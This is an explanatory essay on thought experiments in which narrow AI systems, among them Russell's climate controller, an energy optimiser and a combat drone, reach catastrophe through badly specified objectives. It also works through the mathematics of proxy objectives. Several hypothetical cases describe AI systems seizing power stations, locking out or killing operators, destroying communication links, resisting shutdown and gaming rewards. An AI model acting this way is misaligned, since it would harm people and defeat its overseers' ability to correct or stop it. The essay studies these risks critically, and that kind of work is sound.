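# Catastrophe scenarios from narrow AI systems, such as climate controllers and energy optimisers

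## What the scenarios claim and what "narrow" means

Catastrophe scenarios from narrow AI are thought experiments about a machine with one job, such as steadying the climate or managing an energy supply. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it reaches that goal at the expense of things the goal leaves out, without malice or any malfunction in the ordinary sense. The scenarios are used to argue that a badly chosen goal could be enough to cause a global disaster. An obvious doubt is that a system narrow enough to miss what people meant may not be capable enough to do what the scenario requires.

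Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supplied the climate example. Russell (2019) asked readers of the New York Times to imagine a "superintelligent climate control system" told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. The system concludes that it should do this by reducing the human population to zero. He told much the same story on BBC radio and, as Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, added a milder-looking variant. If the system were forbidden to kill people, it might persuade them to have fewer children until nobody remained.

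In the energy example, a computer's task is to optimise energy. Controlling more generating capacity would raise its score, so it takes over nuclear power stations and keeps the operators out. The score doesn't depend on what happens to the people who relied on those stations.

### The vocabulary, on a thermostat

An objective is the standard for judging whether a machine's actions are better or worse. A thermostat's objective is the temperature set on its dial. Russell describes a "standard model" of machine-building in which people supply an objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions tend to achieve it. He finds the same model outside AI, in autopilots that minimise deviation from level flight.

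The residents of a house want to be comfortable, but the thermostat has only a reading from one sensor on the hall wall. That reading is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the designer's true preferences between outcomes as $r^*$ and the approximation that the system optimises as $\hat{r}$. A house with a hall at the right temperature and a freezing bedroom does well on $\hat{r}$ and badly on $r^*$. The cold bedroom is a side effect, a change to something the objective does not score. Reward hacking instead means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want, for example by running a small heater right beside the sensor. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward for a room free of messes by disabling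 its own vision.

An ordinary thermostat will never do that, because it is not an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word for a system that searches internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but its designer did the searching, and much the same is true of a thermostat. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers a change in how the heater works. An installed thermostat would carry on as before, whereas designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. The designers do the adapting, and most of what looks like purpose in the thermostat is theirs.

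Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that a thermostat is one, because it only compares a reading with a setpoint. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a thermostat is a borderline case. It can be described as a device that heats when the room is too cold or as an agent that keeps the room near the setting, and neither description is simpler. They consider a Go-playing neural network clearly an agent, even without its look-ahead search, because "it plays to win" predicts its moves far more briefly than a list of its internal numbers. For the scenarios, the label matters less than the range of behaviour, since a thermostat cannot arrive at a plan that nobody put into it.

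A more advanced thermostat might plan heating for a whole winter. It would do better if its fuel tank stayed full and nobody switched it off. These are instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help it achieve another goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe this way, because self-preservation and power help with nearly every goal. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same instrumental goals. An ordinary thermostat also needs electricity, but it has no internal representation of that fact, so it cannot act on it.

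The climate controller shows how little hostility the argument needs. Let $C$ be the carbon dioxide concentration and $C_0$ the pre-industrial level, both in parts per million, and let the score be

$$\hat{r} = -|C - C_0|.$$

A plan that ends 2 parts per million away from the target with everybody alive scores −2, while one that ends 1 part per million away with nobody alive scores −1. A system that maximises the score takes the lethal plan, because the formula doesn't count living people. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest, and that an optimiser may then disrupt the rest for even a tiny advantage. The formula doesn't determine whether the lethal plan is available or whether the system could think of it.

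### Three things that can be narrow

Narrow AI usually means a system competent at one task or in one domain. One practical sign of narrowness, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), is that a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure the system when its context or task changes a little. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites image generation and protein structure prediction as narrow capabilities. General-purpose AI, by contrast, can work on many kinds of task.

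A narrow objective is a goal that depends on only one or a few features of the world, and even a highly competent system can have one. A system's reach is everything it can change through its controls, its network access and its influence on people. A system can have wide reach without being intelligent. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either press or not press a button that cuts power to a million houses. By one standard measure of control, the agent has only one bit of influence, but its impact is enormous.

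| System | Competence | Objective | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One comparison | One temperature | One heater |
| Chess engine | Far above human, in one game | Win the game | Moves on a board |
| Grid controller | Balancing supply and demand | A few quantities, such as frequency and cost | Every customer on the network |
| Language-model agent with one task | Broad | The instruction is narrow; the goal it acts on may not be | Whatever its tools and permissions allow, and the people it talks to |

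In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents from 0 to 5 on scales that include "generality" and "efficacy", which are close to the competence and reach columns here. AlphaGo, a Go program similar to the chess engine, gets 1 on both because it masters only one game and can't change anything outside it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model now several generations old, gets 3 on both. They reserve the top efficacy grade, 5, for systems with comprehensive control over a physical environment, such as fully autonomous controllers of critical infrastructure. They mention this example only briefly and don't study a real grid. They also note that the same language model can have a very different profile depending on the tools its users connect to it.

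Their third scale, "goal complexity", fits the objective column less well, because it grades how hard a goal is to pursue as well as how many considerations it contains. AlphaGo gets 2 because its only aim is to win, though winning takes many steps. A system could score higher by breaking one crude number into many subgoals that it must balance and order, as the climate controller would have to do. So a high grade for goal complexity doesn't guarantee that the goal includes what people care about.

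Russell's controller is "superintelligent", meaning that it has a narrow objective but very broad competence, so calling it simply "narrow AI" is misleading. The BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert* reports his worry that machines will become "too competent" at pursuing objectives that people have not thought through. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, from 2013, describes systems that match or beat humans in one area, lack common sense everywhere else, and could knock out an electric grid or damage nuclear plants. These systems have narrow competence and wide reach. The article expects such a disaster to be containable, but only barely. The two worries are nearly opposite, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

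### What has to be true

For a scenario of this family to happen, five things must hold:

1. The objective omits something that matters.
2. The system finds a harmful plan that scores better than the harmless ones.
3. The system has the reach to carry the plan out.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. The harm grows to global scale.

Any goal short enough to write down leaves something out, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers could identify and penalise every possible disruption. Mathematical results about proxies show when such omissions do serious damage. But an omission alone is weak evidence of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned on one common definition, because its goal is undesirable, but nobody would expect it to disempower humanity,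 so the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment.

These scenarios require a harmful plan that scores better than harmless ones, and a system that finds it. Whether such a plan exists depends on the world and the scoring rule. Experiments with systems that optimise the wrong measure show how readily this happens. Competence matters a great deal, and Amodei and colleagues note that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. A controller that models only valves and gas concentrations cannot represent a plan about birth rates.

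Engineers can mostly determine a controller's reach from records of the switches it operates, the networks it connects to and the limits placed on it. Its influence on people is harder to bound. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which builds its own step-by-step argument from a mis-specified goal to extinction, describes a robot confined only by a chalk circle. The robot gives advice on fighting global warming that raises international tension as a side effect, then uses the tension to become indispensable and trusted until people release it. Russell's variant about smaller families also relies on influencing people. An adviser that controls no machinery may therefore have some reach, but only if it is good at persuasion, which is a very different skill from carbon accounting.

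Accident investigations and interlock design are relevant to whether anyone would stop the machine. An interlock is a separate mechanism that stops a machine or keeps it within limits, whatever its controller commands, such as the cut-out that shuts off an overheating boiler. Russell argues that saying we can always use the off switch makes no more sense than saying we can always play better moves than a superhuman chess program. The analogy assumes a machine that predicts people's actions as well as the program predicts chess moves, and the chess program itself cannot prevent someone from unplugging it. Gizmodo's concern is instead that a fast system could do its damage before anyone understood what was happening, which would require no insight into people.

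The premise that the harm would be global has the least direct evidence. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a global disaster or human extinction, and smaller harms count as accidents. There is no record of such catastrophes to study, so the support comes from expert judgement and extrapolation from smaller events. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialised agents are unlikely to generate systemic effects across several sectors. Electricity seems a difficult case for that view, because most other sectors depend on it.

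Since a scenario needs all five premises to hold, its probability is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one given those before it. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the result is about 3%, and if each is 90%, it is about 59%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk. The premises are also far from independent, because a more capable system is more likely to find the harmful plan, extend its reach and get round its operators.

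### Two routes to harm

The system can harm people as a side effect, or by seizing resources or control as an instrumental goal. A side effect in this sense can be part of the system's plan. In the climate scenario, the plan is to remove people because they emit carbon dioxide, but their deaths still count as a side effect because the objective does not measure them.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why it matters whether a system seeks power. Systems that do not may still do a lot of harm, but the power they already have limits it, and they will not try to keep that power when humans move to stop them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts power-seeking AI with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which are hard to clean up but do not resist the attempt.

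On the side-effect route, somebody must have given the system wide reach at the start, but its competence can be narrow, as the button wired to a million houses shows. On the instrumental route, the system can start with modest reach because gaining more is part of the plan, but it must understand a good deal outside its task, including how to get into other systems, how operators behave and what would make them intervene. The energy example takes this route and is the hardest to call "narrow". The climate example combines the two routes. The deaths are a side effect, but killing everyone would take far more power than a carbon-removal system is likely to start with, and in Russell's version the machine foresees human interference and takes steps to prevent it.

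Empirical evidence for the instrumental route has grown since 2023. That year, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged the formal and theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong for sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems. It judged the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites controlled tests in which self-preservation and similar goals emerged. Those tests were set up to reveal such behaviour, so they are limited evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

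Official assessments concentrate on general-purpose systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "passive" loss of control from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. It says the likelihood of the active kind depends mainly on whether systems have the necessary capabilities and whether they would use them. The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A single-purpose grid controller that blacked out a continent would fall outside that definition.

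## Thought experiments from Wiener to the climate controller

Russell described his climate controller in 2019, almost sixty years after the first thought experiments of this kind appeared. Over those decades, the imagined machines kept simple goals but became much cleverer, going from doing little more than one job to doing nearly anything. This makes the later stories more alarming but less informative about narrow AI.

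### From the bottle factory to the paperclip maker

The usual starting point is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production, six months of unsaleable bottles have piled up, and he goes bankrupt. Another example is a machine that learns to fight a push-button war. Training it on real wars would probably wipe out humanity before it had learned enough, so it has to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country.

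Neither machine needs to understand people. The damage each does depends on what its owners have connected to it, a production line in one case and an arsenal in the other. The earliest of these thought experiments therefore already combined narrow competence with wide reach.

Wiener also cited a real machine, IBM's checkers program, which could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He used it to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The program is good evidence that a narrow system can surprise its maker, but its surprises were limited to checkers, and even there it was clumsy in the endgame.

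In his best-known sentence, Wiener tells designers to make sure that the purpose put into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire ...". People who quote it often leave out his condition that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before it finishes. He compared the operators of such machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot feel the position of their own limbs. An off switch is of little use to operators who can't tell when to press it. A wrong purpose is a much smaller problem in a slow machine that people can watch.

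The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a different view of advanced machines. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) reports that Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964) anticipated "black boxes" that people would use without knowing how they worked, because only the outcome interested them. Lem dismissed the revolt of the machines as a human story projected onto machines, though he expected dangers "that we cannot even imagine today". In his later story *Golem XIV*, the American military tries to instil fixed values, such as the national interest, in a superintelligent computer. The computer declares itself indifferent to American military supremacy and has no interest in power.

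That is roughly the opposite of instrumental convergence. It is fiction, but an intensely curious superintelligence with no interest in gaining power is about as easy to imagine as one that wants every power station on Earth.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, described the worry in a way that suits the question of narrowness better than Wiener's version. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (1984), he warned that the more freedom any servant, programmed or not, has in choosing how to do a job, the more likely we are to find out too late that it misread our goals. By this measure a thermostat is safe because it has only one method. Minsky reserved the phrase "ultimate risk" for programs that use learning to make themselves increasingly powerful, where the slightest carelessness in design could put their goals ahead of ours. Both he and Wiener illustrated the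 point with the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Minsky is also credited with a more specific example, a machine that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The published accounts are second-hand. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Minsky with suggesting, without giving a date, that such a program might take over all the resources of Earth to build bigger computers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, has the machine convert the whole solar system and describes the idea as "possibly" Minsky's. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, remembers a version from around 1990 about perfect chess, in which the machine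 might convert the resources of the universe. In each version, computing becomes an instrumental goal because a hard intellectual task has no natural limit on how much computing would help. None of the versions explains how a theorem prover or a chess program would learn to build a factory.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, dealt with that gap by stipulating a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he gave it the top goal of making paperclips and imagined it turning first the Earth and then growing regions of space into facilities for making them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, mentioned a paperclip machine on a mailing list in March of the same year. Bostrom chose a trivial product to show that great intelligence doesn't bring sensible goals with it, a claim he later named the orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates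 the thesis with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

George Dvorsky's 2013 article for Gizmodo returned to machines more like Wiener's. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities. He imagined a system of that kind controlling something important with a "poorly articulated goal". It would give far too much weight to one consideration and make sweeping changes before anyone could react. He thought infrastructure would be interconnected enough for this by the 2040s, and could only hope that the first such failure would be relatively minor. Dvorsky's scenario is the only one since Wiener's that depends on the machine being stupid outside its speciality.

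Russell's machines, like Bostrom's, are highly intelligent. He was using the legend of King Midas by 2016, when Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* quoted him on a robot that pursues the wrong objective "brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". His climate controller followed in October 2019, described as "very intelligent" on the BBC and "superintelligent" in the New York Times. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell wrote that his concern is with general-purpose AI, so the controller is narrow only in its objective.

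### Scoring three plans for the climate

According to Wells, Russell said on the radio that the system would find that getting rid of people was "the easiest way" to restore the old level of carbon dioxide. This is partly a claim about the carbon cycle, so it can be checked.

In this example, the controller's score is $-|C - 280|$, where $C$ is the carbon dioxide level fifty years from now and 280 is the pre-industrial level, both in parts per million. The starting level is 430, close to today's.

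| Plan | Level after 50 years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated cuts with carbon removal | 350 (invented) | −70 |
| The same kind of removal, expanded with land and power taken from people | 300 (invented) | −20 |
| No people and no removal | 390 (rough estimate) | −110 |

The first two levels are made up to show how the ranking works. Research on what happens after emissions stop puts limits on the third. Land and oceans currently absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit each year. If emissions ended tomorrow, the absorption would continue and the level in the air would start to fall, probably by 2 or 3 parts per million in the first year. The fall would then gradually slow as plants and surface water came into balance with the air, leaving most of the further absorption to depend on the slow mixing of the deep ocean.

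Joos, Roth and colleagues compared carbon-cycle models in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions for the computation of greenhouse gas metrics* (2013). On average across the models, about 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide was still in the air after a century and about a quarter after a thousand years. Even on an Earth without people, the carbon dioxide concentration would therefore probably still be above 280 parts per million in the year 3000.

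Temperature responds even less. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) used 18 models to estimate the Zero Emissions Commitment, the further warming or cooling expected once carbon dioxide emissions stop. In the simulations, emissions ended abruptly after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later the average change in temperature was −0.07 °C, and individual models ranged from −0.36 °C to +0.29 °C. A controller scored on restoring the pre-industrial temperature would gain almost nothing from removing people, beyond preventing further warming.

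The top-ranked plan in the table takes land and power away from people but leaves them alive, while killing everyone ranks last. This looks more like the energy example than like Russell's story.

The ranking of the first and third plans could easily change. If emissions fell in a straight line from about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to zero over 25 years, they would add another 500 billion tonnes. To match an empty planet by year 50, people would have to remove roughly the same amount over the second 25 years, or 20 billion tonnes a year. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) put current removal at about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it through forestry. A climate agreement far more ambitious than any that governments have managed could therefore score lower than the third plan, which leaves nobody on the planet. The third plan misses the target badly, but a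 system that maximises a score would still choose it if the alternatives missed by more.

A fourth plan, with no people and the removal machinery still running, beats all of these because it might reach 280 and score zero. It is also much harder to carry out, because removal at that scale needs electricity, chemicals, pipelines and spare parts, all of which people currently make and maintain. A controller that outlived its operators would have to run most of an industrial economy by itself. Russell's version therefore needs the system to be superintelligent, since one competent only at carbon accounting could not do this.

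The deadline also affects which plans score well. If births stopped tomorrow, the youngest people would be about fifty when the controller took its reading, and most of the emissions over those fifty years would have happened anyway. Russell's milder variant, in which the machine persuades people to have fewer children, therefore scores badly over fifty years. It does better only if the score runs for centuries, or if it rewards holding the level at 280 parts per million permanently, since people could start burning coal again. The phrase "return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level" leaves such questions open, so whoever writes the objective has to settle them.

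Wiener's condition also fits the climate poorly. Carbon dioxide levels take decades to respond, so people would notice a programme of land seizures long before it was complete and would have many chances to object. To prevent this, the plan would need a fast step that disables the opposition, and carbon removal does not provide one.

### Would such a machine be too stupid to be dangerous?

Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, thinks stories of this kind contradict themselves. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he describes an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam, which floods a town without regard for the people who drown. He argues that this scenario and the paperclip maker both require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would also have to be brilliant enough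 to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet make elementary mistakes about what people wanted. Pinker regards interpreting a speaker's intentions in context, and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, as part of intelligence, so he thinks an engineer could not forget to install these abilities in an otherwise brilliant machine.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has similarly argued that a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the machine may be well aware that its plan causes problems for people, but those problems are "none of its concern" if its goal doesn't account for them.

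This reply is sound for a machine with a fixed score. If the table above had another column that accurately recorded how people feel about each plan, the controller would use it to predict who would resist, but the scores would not change.

Pinker's argument is stronger against a machine that takes its instructions in ordinary language. The words must be interpreted before such a machine has a formula to maximise, so interpretation is part of setting the goal. Current language models interpret instructions quite well, and few of them would take "bring carbon dioxide down" to include killing the person who asked. But neither Pinker nor Russell can settle without empirical evidence whether training makes a system act on its best interpretation or on something that merely scored well during training.

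They also disagree about whether designers would prevent such a failure. Pinker expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with serious risks before they do harm. Russell answers that advanced societies also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that a safety culture, where it works, consists of people pointing out ways in which things could fail. He is right about what a safety culture is, but it doesn't follow that this failure would get past one. An ordinary design review ought to catch a rule that ranks an empty planet above a decent climate treaty.

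Russell's reply concerns a machine that models people's wishes and disregards them, so it doesn't apply to a narrow system, which has no such model. Conn's article gives examples of both a narrow system and a more capable one. A robot vacuum cleaner smears a kitten's mess over the living room because it is only executing a procedure. A future household robot, asked for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. The second example is hard to believe for Pinker's reason, since a robot that can plan a meal and catch, butcher and season the meat in an unfamiliar kitchen has probably learned that people don't eat their pets. If it cooked the cat anyway, it more likely understood the family's wishes and disregarded them, as Russell describes.

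The dam is different, and it was a poor example for Pinker's purpose. A controller can flood a town without being brilliant if it has a level sensor, a motor on the gates and a rule that doesn't account for the valley downstream. The objection that the machine is too stupid therefore doesn't rule out this harm. But the harm is limited to the area that floods, so however terrible it is, it counts as an accident in the sense used here.

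A machine could sit between the dam controller and the superintelligence, superhuman in one technical field and ignorant of everything else. Drexler proposed building such systems as a safety measure. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, separates the capacity to learn from knowledge of any particular domain. It proposes controlling what a problem-solver takes in and which specialised knowledge it keeps, so that even a superintelligent solver can do only a limited range of things. Such a solver, working on engineering designs, would have no plans about operators or governments.

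A narrow system could still produce a lethal design, and one of Russell's examples comes close to this. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he imagined a climate conference asking an AI system to de-acidify the oceans. The delegates have learned to be careful about objectives, so they insist that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that does the job quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone dies slowly. Russell adds that the deaths help the machine meet its objective, because they keep the oceans clean. The scenario doesn't depend on that addition, since a narrow chemistry system could design the catalyst without any information about human breathing, and the delegates would release it themselves.

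This is a better scenario for narrow AI than the climate controller, because the system doesn't have to deceive anyone or seize anything. The chemistry is less plausible, however. If the atmosphere lost a quarter of its oxygen, breathing at sea level would be like breathing at 2,400 metres now, slightly higher than Mexico City. People in La Paz or Lhasa would be in serious danger, but most of humanity would not suffocate unless the catalyst consumed about half the oxygen or more. Even a quarter is about 300 trillion tonnes, whereas burning all the known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use less than 1% of the atmosphere's oxygen.

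A chemist who reviewed the proposal would ask what the catalyst was supposed to oxidise. The scenario therefore depends on people releasing a self-multiplying substance into the sea without doing a short calculation. The general worry remains, because a subtler side effect might pass the review.

### A drone story that became a simulation

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, and when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed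 the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

News outlets around the world reported that this had happened in a simulator. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. In early June the society added a correction, in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

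The story has the same plot as Russell's. A machine pursuing a simple score resorts to killing, the designers forbid that particular killing, and the machine finds the next-best way to the same end. The report was easy to believe for anyone who already knew the plot, which is a good reason to be careful with it. The experiment would have provided real evidence about a fairly narrow system if it had taken place, but it didn't, so nobody learned anything about drones from it.

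Hamilton's last remark is half right, in that anyone can see the first scoring rule is defective by reading it, without running a simulation. If the drone earns points for each missile site it destroys and none for obeying, it scores higher by attacking the operator to get more sites. The climate controller's formula is also visibly defective, because it contains no term for living people. A thought experiment can prove that an objective has a gap, and engineers can use the proof to repair it. For instance, deducting points for any strike without approval would remove the drone's incentive to attack either the operator or the tower, if the penalty exceeded the reward.

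But the story leaves out details that determine whether a trained drone would find the gap. The simulator would have to include the operator as an object that weapons can hit, and cut the radio link when the tower falls. The drone would also have to try those attacks often enough during training to learn that they raise its score. If the programmer left the operator out of the simulation, the behaviour would never appear, however bad the scoring rule was.

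The probability depends on details like these, which a storyteller is free to choose. Lem, unlike Minsky, imagined a machine that was curious about everything and had no interest in power. Bostrom has said he doesn't expect the paperclip scenario itself to happen and meant it to illustrate a broader problem. Researchers can estimate how often real systems exploit gaps in their objectives only by building such systems and counting the cases.

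## What mathematics says about objectives that leave things out

Theorists have studied when a capable optimiser must cause harm if its objective leaves something out. The answer depends largely on whether what is left out competes for resources with what the objective rewards.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of $L$ attributes. People want more of every attribute, so their utility $U$ rises with each one. They can't list everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. All the attributes draw on shared resources, represented by a function $C$ that rises with every attribute and must not exceed zero. The robot raises the proxy's value bit by bit, as far as this constraint allows.

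### Ten units of electricity

Suppose a region has ten units of electricity. Carbon removal uses $x$ of them and everything else, including homes and hospitals, uses $y$, so $x + y = 10$. The true value to people is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra unit for either use is worth less than the one before. The robot's proxy is just $x$.

| Carbon removal ($x$, also the proxy) | Everything else ($y$) | True value |
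|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At (2, 8) the robot is useful, because a little more carbon removal adds four times as much value as it takes from everyone else. At (5, 5) the gain and the loss are equal, and the robot should stop, but it continues because its score is still rising. By (8, 2) the true value has fallen back to its starting level, and it falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. An inspector who watched only the transfer of the first three units would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together.

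Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general under two conditions. First, for any given level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push utility down to any chosen level, whatever method the robot uses. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because they can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the robot keeps returning to acceptable states.

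Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. If the true value were $x + y$, every way of dividing the electricity would be worth 10, and a robot that gave all of it to carbon removal would do no harm. People don't value hospitals that way, so the condition is plausible.

The second condition is less secure. If the wiring guaranteed at least 3 units for everything else, the robot would stop at (7, 3), where the true value is 3.04, better than at the start. If it guaranteed only 1 unit, the robot would stop where the true value is 2.20, worse than at the start. An interlock can enforce such a minimum even if the robot has no information about why hospitals matter.

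The paper's example is a recommender system for online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score the system on only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls below its starting point, and the same happens whichever two attributes the designers pick. The loss may also be modest. In the example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises the sum of the two scored attributes ends at a total of about 14, when the best possible total is 20.

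In this model the robot can eventually bring about any feasible state that improves its proxy. The theorem therefore assumes that the robot can both find the harmful plan and carry it out, assumptions that may not hold for a narrow system. For example, a controller that can only shift power between two carbon-removal plants cannot take any from a hospital, however long it runs.

The proxy also has no ceiling, whereas Russell's climate controller has a target. A robot with a target of $x = 6$ would stop at (6, 4), with a true value of 3.18. One with a target of 9.9 would cause the damage shown in the last row of the table. Restoring 280 parts per million within fifty years looks more like the second target, since even large-scale removal with seized land and power fell short of it in the earlier example. An instruction to "optimise energy" may have no stopping point.

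Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example this makes the robot safe but useless, because at (2, 8) all ten units are in use and $y$ cannot fall. If the region were using only 7 units, at (2, 5), the robot could put the idle 3 into carbon removal and raise the true value from 2.30 to 3.22. It is hard to specify what the robot must leave alone, because the designers may not know which attributes they forgot.

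The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. Operators score whatever people currently care about most at the margin, then revise the choice or switch the robot off. They would score $x$ at (2, 8) and stop the robot at (5, 5). Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot doesn't waste resources, since one that destroyed a great deal of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$ would have to be off from the start. The world must also change slowly compared with the operators' reactions. In 1960 Wiener made the same point about speed.

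### Nothing omitted, but the wrong weights

Designers might hope to avoid the theorem's conclusion by including everything in the objective, at least roughly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth made a related criticism in 2026, arguing that the model covers only proxies that drop attributes, when a proxy could keep them all in simplified form.

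Cross and colleagues show that an objective can include every attribute people value and still lead to a bad outcome. They study proxies that rise with every such attribute but trade them off at different rates. If people would hate a state in which nothing can improve unless something else gets worse, some proxy of this kind ranks that state highest. One of their examples is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and which ends up sacrificing satisfaction entirely.

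In the electricity example, an extreme error in the weights is almost as bad as leaving an attribute out, but a moderate error does little damage. The proxy $0.99 \ln x + 0.01 \ln y$ includes both uses, yet its maximum is at (9.9, 0.1), the same disaster as before. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot settles at (6, 4) and people are better off than at the start.

A small reward for the wrong thing can also matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a goal is worth $M$ points but can be reached only occasionally, and the proxy mistakenly gives $M/20$ points for standing at a stepping stone on the way. Similarly, the controller of a large battery might earn 100 points for discharging it to carry a town through an emergency, and 5 points for each day it stays full. If recharging takes about 100 days, helping the town earns roughly 1 point a day and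 keeping the battery full earns 5. The controller therefore keeps it full, and the town gets no power from it. This takes very little competence, though the harm is local.

Cross and colleagues also give a railway example, in which an agent controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. The switches can be set in four ways.

| Setting | Value to people | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
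| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but still chooses the crash. To exclude every such agent, a test would have to allow no errors. That is feasible with four settings, but 20 two-way switches have over a million possible settings.

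The result is worse for a continuous world. If a test lets the agent's values differ noticeably from people's in some fraction of cases, however small, then some proxy will pass the test and still rank the worst state for people highest. The proof constructs this proxy by taking people's true values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, along with some smaller adjustments.

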